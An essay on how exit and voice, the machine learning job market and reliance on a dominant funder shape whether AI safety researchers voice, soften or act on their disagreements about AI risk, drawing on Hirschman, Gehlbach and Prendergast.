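Hirschman thought that members argue less when they can easily leave, but also that their arguments carry more weight when they can leave. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) showed how these seemingly contradictory claims can both be true.

In his model, leaders and members have to agree on a policy that divides a benefit of 1 between them. If the members leave, each side receives a smaller outside value instead. The two outside values add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain by staying together. The members can organise themselves, at some loss to themselves, and then bargain with the leaders so that the two sides split the gain from staying together equally. If they do not organise, the leaders offer them just enough to keep them from leaving.

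Suppose the outside value is 0.2 for the members and 0.3 for the leaders, and the gain from staying together is 0.5. Members who do not organise receive 0.2. Organised members also receive half the gain, for a total of 0.45. The extra 0.25 makes organising worthwhile if it costs 0.2. Now suppose better job offers raise the members' outside value to 0.5. Organising would then give them 0.6, which is more than before because their threat to leave is stronger. But they already receive 0.5 without organising, and the extra 0.1 does not cover the cost. The better offers therefore make members less likely to use voice, even though it would be more effective.

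The members organise only if the cost w is less than (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)/2, where q<sub>C</sub> and q<sub>L</sub> are the outside values of the members and the leaders. The members in the example have no reason to regret their silence, since they now get 0.5, whereas organising left them with 0.25 after subtracting w. But a research field loses the staff's criticism, because the leaders have made a concession to keep their staff and nobody has heard what the staff thought was wrong.

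Organising also adds only 0.1 if the leaders' outside value rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the members' stays at 0.2. Researchers whom a company could replace within a week therefore have little reason to send a delegation to its managers, even if they are unhappy and have no better job to go to.

Gehlbach used the same model to separate two kinds of loyalty. The first, which he called an exit tax, makes leaving more painful. A researcher who cannot bear to part from her colleagues has a worse alternative to staying, so the leaders can offer her less. She may respond by arguing, but she is still worse off than she would have been without the attachment. The second, a voice subsidy, makes arguing less unpleasant. A researcher who thinks she owes it to her organisation to speak up has this kind of loyalty, and she benefits from it if she argues.

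Gehlbach also found that leaders always gain by making voice harder but do not always gain by making exit harder, because members with nowhere to go are more likely to organise. OpenAI's former exit agreements fit this pattern because they discouraged criticism but left employees free to leave. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth a great deal of money.

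Nobody actually leaves in Gehlbach's model, because the members are all alike and everyone knows what everyone else wants. He presented it as a first step and listed these assumptions among its faults. If members differ, leaders may be glad to see the most outspoken ones leave, just as the owner of Hirschman's lazy monopoly is glad to lose the customers who complain most.

Hirschman concluded that voice works best where members can leave, but not too easily, and he used political parties as an example. Where many similar parties compete, an unhappy member can easily switch to another, and in a one-party state she has no other party to join. Where there are two parties with quite different positions, she can leave but would rather not, so she has a reason to fight for change in her own party and can threaten to leave if it doesn't change.

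Some evidence for this comes from the last months of East Germany. Gehlbach cites a 2003 study in which Pfaff and Kim compared emigration and protest across localities. More emigration went with more protest where few people were leaving, but with less protest where many were. This is a correlation from a collapsing dictatorship and may not hold in a research institute. But it fits the idea that some departures encourage the people who remain, while too many take away the people who would have protested.

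### Dangers that follow the leaver

In the calculations above, a new job frees Maria from the policy she dislikes. Hirschman pointed out that leaving does not always have this effect. A parent who moves her child from a public school to a private one is no longer a customer of the public school, but she still lives among people it educated. If the school gets worse without her complaints, she will be affected too. He extended the point from public goods, which are available to everyone, to what he called public evils, which nobody can avoid. An official whose government is heading for a disastrous war will suffer from the war even if he resigns.

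Human extinction is the extreme case. A researcher who believes her employer's AI may kill everyone is no safer working elsewhere, so she has every reason to care what the company does after she leaves. Hirschman thought that someone in this position is really choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside, and should ask where she would be more effective. Coxon chose voice from outside by resigning publicly from Anthropic.

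The same reasoning can keep a person in her job. If her departure would make the company even slightly more reckless, she would share the consequences, and a slight difference matters more when the danger is greater. Hirschman argued that as an organisation gets worse, a member becomes more convinced that she must stay to prevent something worse still, so leaving gets harder the longer she puts it off. He was thinking of officials who disliked the Vietnam War but rarely resigned from President Johnson's government. Each could believe that he was a restraining influence, while his colleagues grew used to his objections and treated him as an official devil's advocate.

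Even so, Hirschman thought such people should sometimes stay. If a government had the power to cause a catastrophe, he wanted some doubters inside it when the crisis came, even if they had made many compromises to remain. A worried researcher at an AI company can justify staying in the same way, and she may be right, though she would probably believe this even if she were wrong.

### Loud and quiet departures

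A researcher who thinks the danger is small has less reason to stay and try to restrain her company, or to criticise it after she leaves. Suppose that criticism by one former employee would remove a hundredth of whatever extinction risk the company creates. If she puts that risk at 30 per cent, she can expect to reduce it by 0.3 percentage points, an enormous achievement for a few weeks' work. If she puts it at 0.1 per cent, she can expect a reduction 300 times smaller. She may still regret that her former colleagues are wasting their careers and other people's money, but that is far less bad than extinction, and it hardly affects her once she has changed jobs.

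Dissenters who think the risk is higher than estimated should therefore tend either to leave their employers loudly or to stay too long because they overestimate their influence from inside, while those who think it is lower should tend to leave quietly. This prediction is an inference from Hirschman's writing on public evils, not one he made himself, and no study has tested it on AI researchers.

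Christiano is a clear exception. He had a high estimate, but he did not denounce OpenAI when he left in 2021 to found a research organisation. Among sceptics, the exceptions include Garfinkel, Belrose and Pope, who all made their doubts public, and the founders of Mechanize, who criticised the case for AI doom after leaving Epoch AI.

The lower-risk exceptions suggest that the prediction needs qualifying. Someone who thinks the danger is small may also think that the alarm about it does serious harm, for example by leading to bad laws or delaying useful medicines. She cannot escape those laws by changing jobs either, so she has as much reason to keep arguing as anyone who fears a public evil. The prediction is more plausible for lower-risk dissenters who think their colleagues' alarm merely wastes effort.

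### Should worried researchers quit?

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, contributors to LessWrong and the EA Forum argued at length about whether other worried employees of AI companies should follow him. Most accepted that the danger was serious but disagreed about where a person who believes this can do the most good, which is the choice Hirschman described.

Supporters of staying usually begin by asking who would take the job instead. The post *Do you work at an AI lab?* asked lab employees to quit. In a later exchange about it, a commenter who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent argued for staying, because the replacement would probably be almost as good at the work but care far less about the danger. The commenter also hoped that worried staff would still be there when many of them could try to persuade their bosses to pause.

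In 2026 others applied this argument to the whole workforce. If everyone who feared AI had left earlier, they said, the companies would now admit to fewer incidents involving their models and be less willing to accept regulation. One commenter guessed that a campaign to shame researchers into quitting would slow AI development by 1 per cent and reduce the field's awareness of the risk by 10 per cent. These numbers were illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

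Supporters of quitting replied that the case for staying assumes an employee who leaves will do nothing more to oppose the company. She can put the same effort into opposing it from outside, and former employees have the standing to raise money for new safety organisations. Whether staying or leaving is better depends on how far the company is from changing its mind. One commenter thought that Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have by staying.

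They also doubted that safety work inside the companies makes anyone safer. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell, which intensified the race between companies. A defender of staying accepted the example but argued that future safety methods will probably make AI more useful too, so a researcher who avoids everything that could help the companies will contribute little to safety. Thinking about careers won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how alignment works.

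Several people worried that a well-paid job could distort a person's judgement. An employee who plans to change the company's culture will spend her days among colleagues who do not share her fears, and over time she may come to think as they do. Others added that respected researchers who stay give the whole company credibility, even if their own work is harmless.

A popular post on LessWrong suggested that, instead of quitting or carrying on, employees should openly refuse to do work they consider harmful and let the company decide whether to dismiss them. According to the post, a dismissal on moral grounds would embarrass the managers more than a resignation and would damage the trust of the remaining staff. Critics answered that the managers would be too clever to dismiss a dissenter. They could give her a comfortable job without influence and wait for a mistake that justified firing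 her. Outsiders can also verify a resignation easily, but they cannot check whether someone who stays is really refusing anything. A researcher at OpenAI reported having joined with a commitment to avoid harmful work, including work on capabilities, but called the experience unusual and credited an easygoing manager and an existing reputation.

The only systematic evidence raised in the debate concerned politics. A democracy campaigner on the EA Forum cited a 2024 study by Pinckney and Trilling of countries whose elected governments were eroding democratic institutions. People inside important institutions succeeded 67 per cent of the time when they refused to cooperate, compared with 33 per cent when they protested verbally. Campaigns that relied mainly on quiet outreach to an institution moved it towards democracy in about 39 per cent of cases. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure produced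 worse results than no campaign.

The campaigner concluded that AI employees should consider refusing specific tasks and quietly winning over colleagues before they resign. But the study covered few cases, and its figures are only correlations. People may be more willing to refuse cooperation where a government is already weak, which would make refusal look more effective than it is. A reader objected that governments can use violence and AI companies cannot, so speaking out is safer for AI employees. The campaigner answered that most of the people in the study had risked their careers and friendships rather than prison.

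The game with Maria and Joan shows a problem with the argument about replacements. If a company can easily replace a researcher, she cannot expect much bargaining power when she objects, though she may still do useful safety work or persuade colleagues because she is right. Open refusal has the same problem, since it works only if the managers would rather change the work than lose her. A large group is harder to replace than one person, so some contributors proposed a strike or a union.

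Supporters of quitting could say that Hubinger might never have stated his own estimate so bluntly if Coxon had not resigned. Supporters of staying could point out that Hubinger was able to speak as a current leader of Anthropic's safety research only because he had stayed.

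## How much does the machine learning job market lower the cost of leaving?

In the game between a researcher and her managers, Maria and Joan differed only in that Maria had a good job offer. Many AI safety researchers are in Maria's position, because AI companies pay very well for their skills.

Recent pay figures give an idea of how well machine learning jobs pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is a March advertisement for a safety post at a frontier laboratory. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertises a similar post at a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. For universities, the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives the median pay at each rank, based on a 2025 survey of computing departments.

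| Post | Pay | Midpoint, or pay scaled up to twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |
| Researcher, METR | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| Full professor | $203,943 for nine months | about $272,000 |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 for nine months | about $175,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $66,504 for nine months | about $89,000 |

Suppose Maria earns $350,000 at METR and Anthropic offers her $425,000. Staying costs her $75,000 a year before tax. An assistant professor with the same offer would give up about $250,000 a year by staying, even if she found summer work at her usual rate.

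The figure for METR depends heavily on which salaries and listings are compared. If Maria were at the top of METR's range and Anthropic offered her the bottom of its own, she would lose $100,000 a year by moving. A second METR listing, *Member of Technical Staff*, gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000, which would reduce the difference between the midpoints to about $30,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a June listing, gives only $350,000, and at that salary Maria would gain nothing except shares. METR also seems to have raised its pay quickly, since it offered $158,000 to $276,000 for a similar post in April 2025. METR is only one organisation, and smaller non-profits may pay much less.

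Anthropic adds shares to the salary, which could matter more than the $75,000. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes share packages that can turn a laboratory's early employees into billionaires. Shares attract people to a laboratory but also make it harder to leave. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The job market has therefore made it much cheaper to leave a university or a non-profit than a laboratory.

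### When an offer frees a dissenter to argue

A higher-paying offer can tempt Maria to leave METR before she has argued with anyone, because every month she stays to argue is a month at the lower salary. It can also free her to argue, because if she falls out with her colleagues, she can find another job without their good opinion.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long the argument takes. Suppose Maria has no offer, and losing her job would leave her $200,000 worse off by the time she found another. If open dissent carries a one in five chance of this, her expected loss from speaking up is $40,000. The offer from Anthropic removes that danger, but now she gives up $75,000 for each year she stays to argue. The offer therefore makes it cheaper for her to speak if she can make her case in three months, when she gives up about $19,000, but far more expensive if she needs two years,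 when she gives up $150,000. The two effects balance at about six months for Maria, and at about two months for the assistant professor, who gives up $250,000 a year.

All these numbers except the salaries are invented, and they cover only money. They still suggest when an offer should encourage a researcher to argue and when it should encourage her to leave. An offer should encourage argument where the pay gap is small, the point is quick to make and the offer will still be there afterwards. This fits Hirschman's view that exit should be possible but not too easy. An offer should also do more to encourage argument where dissent is dangerous. In a tolerant organisation, Maria could have spoken up safely without an offer, so having one only tempts her to leave.

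Her decision also depends on whether she thinks her colleagues overestimate or underestimate the risk. Many people accept lower pay at a non-profit because they think the work may help prevent a catastrophe. A researcher who decides the catastrophe is very unlikely loses much of that reason, and the $75,000 starts to look like a waste. A researcher who decides it is more likely than her colleagues think has a stronger reason to do the work, and the best offers may come from companies she believes are endangering everyone. She might join a safety team there, but she could well refuse to make the models more capable. The job market should therefore draw away more dissenters who think the risk is overestimated than dissenters who think it is underestimated.

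### Engineers, strategists and organisers

Joan, who has no offer, could be a community builder who runs reading groups and workshops for students interested in AI safety. ZipRecruiter lists a post of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. Joan's most valuable assets are her knowledge of the field and her contacts in it, and most other employers have little use for either. An engineer who trains models for safety experiments, by contrast, can train them for almost any technology company. Policy researchers are probably in between. They can move to a government department or a think tank that works on something else, but they would no longer use much of their expertise.

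If this is right, engineers who doubt the prevailing estimate should leave more often than doubters in strategy, policy and community-building roles, and should speak more freely while they remain. Doubters in those other roles should tend to stay and say little. Hirschman expected captive members to be vocal, but he was thinking of customers and voters, who do not usually risk their income by complaining. Joan does risk hers, and because her job includes persuading students that the danger is worth devoting their careers to, saying that her colleagues overstate it would also cast doubt on the job.

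Silence of this kind would be a particular loss among strategists, because the field would hear less from some of the people who have studied the chance of extinction most. A strategist's work often consists of examining the arguments for it, whereas an engineer can do good experiments for years without forming her own view.

The known cases do not fit this prediction well. Garfinkel and Grace worked on strategy and forecasting, and they published two of the best-known critiques of the case for AI risk without leaving the field. Both were already respected, and their employers valued this kind of work, so they may have had little to fear. A junior organiser with the same doubts would be in a weaker position, but if she kept them to herself, her case would not be among the known ones.

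### The founders of Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from Epoch AI, started a company called Mechanize. Epoch, an institute that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, measures and forecasts progress in AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise office tasks, and its stated aim was to fully automate the economy. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay for about another month.

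Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had all expressed their doubts about AI risk openly. In an April 2024 post on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an EA Forum page he started in 2020, Barnett (2020) summarised the views that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to regulate it heavily. He said he spent much of his time disputing arguments for AI risk, and readers voted the post up to 134 points. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2045 or later. They thought an intelligence explosion was implausible and the usual framing of the alignment problem was mistaken, but they expected the economy to double every year or two.

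It is harder to say how low their risk estimates were. On LessWrong, Barnett had put the chance of doom this century at below 20 per cent if there was no global pause, compared with the 80 per cent or more that he attributed to several people at MIRI. If he meant a figure close to 20, he would have been within the middle half of answers at the 2026 summit. He also put the chance that all intelligent life would go extinct this century at about 1 per cent, but that is a different outcome, because AI could kill every human and survive.

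Part of the dispute was about how much risk is worth taking. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) justified faster development largely by its benefits to billions of people alive today, such as earlier medical advances. Someone who gives most weight to those people may accept a risk that someone thinking mainly of future generations would refuse, even if they agree on its size.

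The founders were dissenters in the AI safety field but hardly at Epoch. Epoch AI published a podcast in which Erdil discussed getting away from "utopia vs. doom" narratives, and it wished the founders well when they left. Jaime Sevilla, who had started Epoch with Besiroglu, said that he too had become more sceptical of AI risk and on balance supported faster development. He had turned down chances to join major AI laboratories because he thought he could do more good at Epoch. Sevilla therefore had good outside options, but he stayed and spoke openly about his scepticism. Besiroglu had already left MIT out of frustration. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was hard to hire people there and that his supervisor had little interest in some of the work he wanted to do. He helped to found Epoch partly because he was tired of bad arguments about the future of AI.

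The response to Mechanize was often angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was gentler. According to the Arab Times, he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see them automate human labour, which he thought would be a great loss for most people.

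On the EA Forum, the argument was mostly about whether the founders had betrayed anyone. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, had supported Epoch, and critics felt that safety money had helped train people who would now speed up AI. Barnett replied that no donations had gone into the company, that it did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks or data, and that past funding did not oblige him to share the funders' opinions for life. He said he still considered himself an effective altruist. Several commenters took his side, pointing out that he could not be disloyal to a cause he had never accepted. Others faulted people for having assumed that Epoch shared their fears.

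I find the most worrying replies to be those about hiring.

Some commenters concluded that organisations close to the movement should check more carefully that new staff share its values. One critic of Mechanize feared that funders who wanted a range of views in forecasting organisations would now hesitate to pay for it. Either response would make it harder for the next person with a low estimate of AI risk to get a job where she could argue for it.

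The founders kept arguing after they left. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering little evidence. They considered the book the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They argued that training shapes an AI system far more precisely than evolution shaped humans, and that developers have made their models safer by trial and error. An EA Forum member reposted the essay there in January 2026, and it reached 108 points.

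On LessWrong, a reader who admired the essay complained that nobody there had discussed it. One person responded to its argument, saying that practice on weak models may not help if developers have only one chance to get a powerful one right. Others said they had little interest in the founders' arguments because they disapproved of how the company had started. The founders had therefore lost some of their audience by leaving. A financial interest is a fair reason to read an argument more carefully, but Barnett's doubts cannot have come from the company, because he had made them public a year before it existed.

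The financial interest did become very large. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* described talks in which Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that the deal was complete and that Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August. The founders could not have counted on this in April 2025, but it shows that the market can offer someone who leaves much more than a higher salary.

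### Changing employer within the field

Anthropic is advertising a safety job, so if Maria accepts the offer, she will leave METR but stay in the AI safety field. Such moves are common among the field's best-known researchers. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had come second to products there, and joined Anthropic the same month. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR. Joe Carlsmith wrote a widely read report on existential risk from AI while at the funder Open Philanthropy, and moved to Anthropic in 2025.

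A researcher who moves in this way stays in the field, but her old employer loses a possible critic. She may also stop being a dissenter if she chooses a workplace where her estimate is common. If many researchers did this, each organisation would become more uniform while the spread of opinion across the field stayed the same, and researchers who disagree would have fewer chances to argue in everyday conversation.

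Nolan reported data on Google DeepMind's loss of researchers to rival companies, but turnover figures alone do not show how many of those who left were dissenters.

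## What does reliance on one large funder do to the cost of disagreeing?

A researcher who moves from Epoch AI to Redwood Research gets a new manager and new colleagues, but she may still depend on the same donor, because Coefficient Giving has supported both organisations. If she fears that this donor would hold her risk estimate against her, changing employers does not make it much safer for her to speak.

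Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly directs the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation is Good Ventures. According to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, the organisation changed its name as it began offering free advice to anyone with a large sum to give away. Other donors had already given more than $300 million on its recommendation, but mostly for global health, so this had done little to reduce AI safety's dependence on one couple.

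### How concentrated the money is

For part of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He expected newer donors, such as Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, to help cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

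The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists what the largest philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they will probably give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
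| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The smaller funders on the list add less than $50 million in either year. Coefficient Giving therefore supplied almost three quarters of the listed money in 2025. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56 per cent in 2026, because its giving will more than double while the combined total of the others grows about fivefold.

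These figures are rough. Many are best guesses, some grants may appear in two rows, and the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving leaves out its undisclosed grants. The forecast for Longview doubles the amount it seems to have distributed in the first half of the year.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged the problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), writing that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. It also said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If such a grantee insists on an even split, it can accept another dollar from Good Ventures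 only after raising a dollar elsewhere. A new donor then increases the grantee's funding by more than the donation itself, and also makes the grantee less dependent on a single funder.

None of this includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The sums are probably large. A hundred alignment researchers at the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised salary range would earn $42.5 million a year, excluding shares and computing costs, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025. An Anthropic researcher doesn't need to please Coefficient Giving, but she depends on a single employer.

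### Money from the companies and their staff

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest newcomer in the table. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and promised in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year. Most of this will not go to research on extinction. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes plans for medical research, jobs and community programmes, and a programme on "AI resilience" run by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. The resilience programme covers children's use of AI and natural epidemics as well as model safety.

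Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give far more. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, or fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half of employees take part. In October 2026 the company committed a further 5 per cent of its shares to its own fund, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* noted that the company had not yet announced who would govern the fund.

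Little of this money has reached AI safety groups so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the pledges may not be enforceable, and donors may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare. KSL quoted Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who expects his organisation to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

More donors will make disagreement easier only if the donors disagree with each other. A researcher who thinks the risk is lower and loses one funder's support gains nothing from a second funder with the same view of the risk as the first. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) raised this possibility, noting that many staff at the groups that monitor AI companies already share a worldview with many Anthropic employees. The two sources of money are also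 linked through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. If new donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the field will have more money, but the people who distribute it will bring few new opinions.

Dissenters who think AI risk is underestimated worry instead about funders' ties to AI companies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reported the accusation without evidence that would settle it. A funder could also turn PauseAI down because it expects a campaign to stop AI development to fail. But an Anthropic employee whose wealth depends on the company's shares has a reason to prefer safety work that does not slow the company down.

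METR tries to protect its independence by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large laboratories. METR's rule makes its judgements of the companies more credible, but also leaves it with fewer possible donors, and so perhaps more dependent on each.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a subtler danger. Effective altruists urged people to work on AI safety, some of them grew rich at AI companies, and their donations now support the groups that oversee those companies. A donor can ask whether such a group is cost-effective, but she may find it harder to notice that her financial interests have influenced what she and her friends count as cost-effective.

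### Why a grantee might shade her estimate

In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how an employee can come to echo her boss even if he does not demand flattery. In Prendergast's model, a manager asks a worker to investigate a question. The manager cannot see how hard she works or check her answer against the truth, but he has an imperfect opinion of his own, so he rewards her when her report comes close to it. This is a sensible way to encourage effort because, if both are estimating the same quantity, a careful report will usually be closer to his opinion than a lazy guess.

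Rewarding a worker for matching her manager's opinion works well as long as she has no idea what he thinks. Her best guess at his opinion is then her best guess at the truth, so she reports it honestly. Once she has a hint of his opinion, she can increase her reward by moving her report towards it. A stronger reward makes her work harder but also makes her distort her report more, and Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to weaken the reward to hear what she really thinks.

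Nobody can check a grantee's estimate of AI risk against past extinctions, so the funder has to judge her work partly by whether it seems sensible. An estimate close to the funder's own will tend to seem sensible.

Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 5 per cent and thinks the funder believes it is 30 per cent. If she gives accuracy 60 per cent of the weight and pleasing the funder 40 per cent, she reports 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 per cent. This weighted average is much simpler than Prendergast's model, but in both, the report depends on what the person making it thinks the reader wants.

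The funder cannot easily tell how far a grantee has shaded her estimate toward his view. If he knew her guess about his view and the weight she gave it, he could subtract 12 from her answer of 15 per cent, divide by 0.6 and recover the 5 per cent she believes. Without that knowledge, he cannot distinguish her answer from that of a colleague who sincerely believes 15 per cent. If ten grantees who believe 5 per cent all report 15, he will think ten experts independently arrived at 15, which is three times what any of them believes.

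Suppose he then revises his estimate to halfway between his old one and the one they reported. It falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent, when honest reports would have lowered it to 17.5. After asking ten experts, he is more confident than before in an estimate that the experts would still consider too high.

Grantees who think the risk is higher than the funder does also move their reported estimates towards the funder's. One who believes the risk is 60 per cent, and gives the same weight to pleasing the funder, reports 48. Her belief is 55 percentage points above that of the grantee who believes 5, but their reports differ by only 33, so opinion in the field looks more uniform than it is.

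A grantee may shift her reported estimate towards the funder's even if he wants to hear disagreement and has never turned down an applicant over a risk estimate. She only has to believe that agreeing with him helps, and she may be wrong about what he thinks. If his estimate is 10 per cent and hers is lower, but she thinks his is 15, she might report 15, which is higher than either of them believes. She could easily misjudge his view, since estimates change. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, but he later raised his estimate to more than 10.

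The mechanism should be weaker where a funder can check the work directly. An engineer who builds a tool for detecting deception in AI models can show that it works, whatever she thinks about the risk of extinction. A strategist who mainly produces arguments about the size of that risk has more to gain from knowing what the funder already believes.

A large funder also makes exit less effective as a warning. Suppose that four of an institute's twenty researchers decide its estimate is far too high and leave for technology companies. The institute still has its grant, just as the Nigerian railway still had its subsidy, and its director may be relieved to see the critics go, like the owner of a lazy monopoly. He has more to fear from losing the funder, so he has good reason to listen to the funder more closely than to his staff.

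The comparison with the railway is not exact, because a funder can refuse to renew a grant if good researchers keep leaving, and can call the four who left to ask why. But those researchers may be reluctant to answer frankly if they hope to apply for a grant one day.

### What people say about holding back

The evidence that people in the field hide their disagreements from funders is mostly testimony. Much of it dates from January 2023, soon after FTX collapsed, when many effective altruists were unusually willing to criticize their movement.

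The longest example is "Doing EA Better", an anonymous post of more than 20,000 words on the EA Forum. About ten effective altruists contributed, most of whom worked on existential risk. They had written most of it before FTX failed. They said they were anonymous because open criticism could harm their careers, their access to the community and their chances of funding. In their view, Open Philanthropy's near-monopoly in many areas of existential risk made even individual grantmakers very powerful.

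The contributors accepted that prominent grantmakers sincerely wanted a range of views, but did not trust them to act on this in practice. They had seen few deeply critical projects win grants, had noticed that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and pointed to the trouble that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had after writing a critical paper. They also feared that an applicant who admitted an unorthodox view to one funder could lose her chances with all of them, because funders and senior researchers knew one another well.

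Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. If few critical projects receive money, the reason may be prejudice, but it may also be that few people propose them or that the proposals are poor. Readers cannot check the private experiences of anonymous contributors. They also cannot tell from the post how many others felt the same, because the contributors found each other through conversations among friends.

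"Doing EA Better" distinguished shallow criticism from deep criticism. Shallow criticism adjusts a number within an accepted framework, for instance by rating a project 12 per cent higher, while deep criticism suggests that people have spent years on a mistake. The contributors thought that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism and resist deep criticism. A dispute over p(doom) can be either kind. A researcher who argues for 8 per cent instead of 12 makes a technical correction, but one who argues for 0.1 per cent implies that much of the funder's money has gone to the wrong problem.

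In the same month, RobertM (2023) wrote about this fear in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, though he did not share it. He had moved to Berkeley the previous summer to work on LessWrong, and he kept meeting people who withheld criticism, often because it might annoy an important funder. He said he was relying on personal experience, not a rigorous survey. He thought people exaggerated the danger, but he argued that they should speak even if it was real, because others could discover that a funder had retaliated against an accurate critic only if they saw both the criticism and the lost grant. He also wanted the community to support anyone who suffered for a well-argued criticism, though he was unsure how.

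RobertM admitted that being brave was less risky for him. He had been a software engineer for years before he joined LessWrong, and he could return to the industry if he offended every funder and employer in the field. He is like Maria, who has a good job offer, and his advice is harder to follow for someone like Joan, who has no offer.

The most concrete case came from a commenter on his post, who had once thought that people who feared criticising the movement were merely anxious. Then an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, rejected the commenter's job application because the commenter did not accept that view. The commenter did not object to the decision and was glad to learn the reason, but concluded that the fears were more justified than they had seemed. This is only indirect evidence about grants and risk estimates,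 because the case concerns a job and a moral view.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many AI safety researchers have hidden or softened a risk estimate because of a funder. Such a survey would be difficult, because people who fear a funder may also distrust a promise of anonymity. The testimony shows that some people held back and gave funding as a reason. We can't tell from it whether they were one in fifty or one in three, or whether the funder would have minded.

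### When the funder paid for disagreement

Two months after these posts, Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. One topic was the probability that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do most human intellectual work) by 2043. The other was the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, would reward essays according to how much they informed the judges' thinking.

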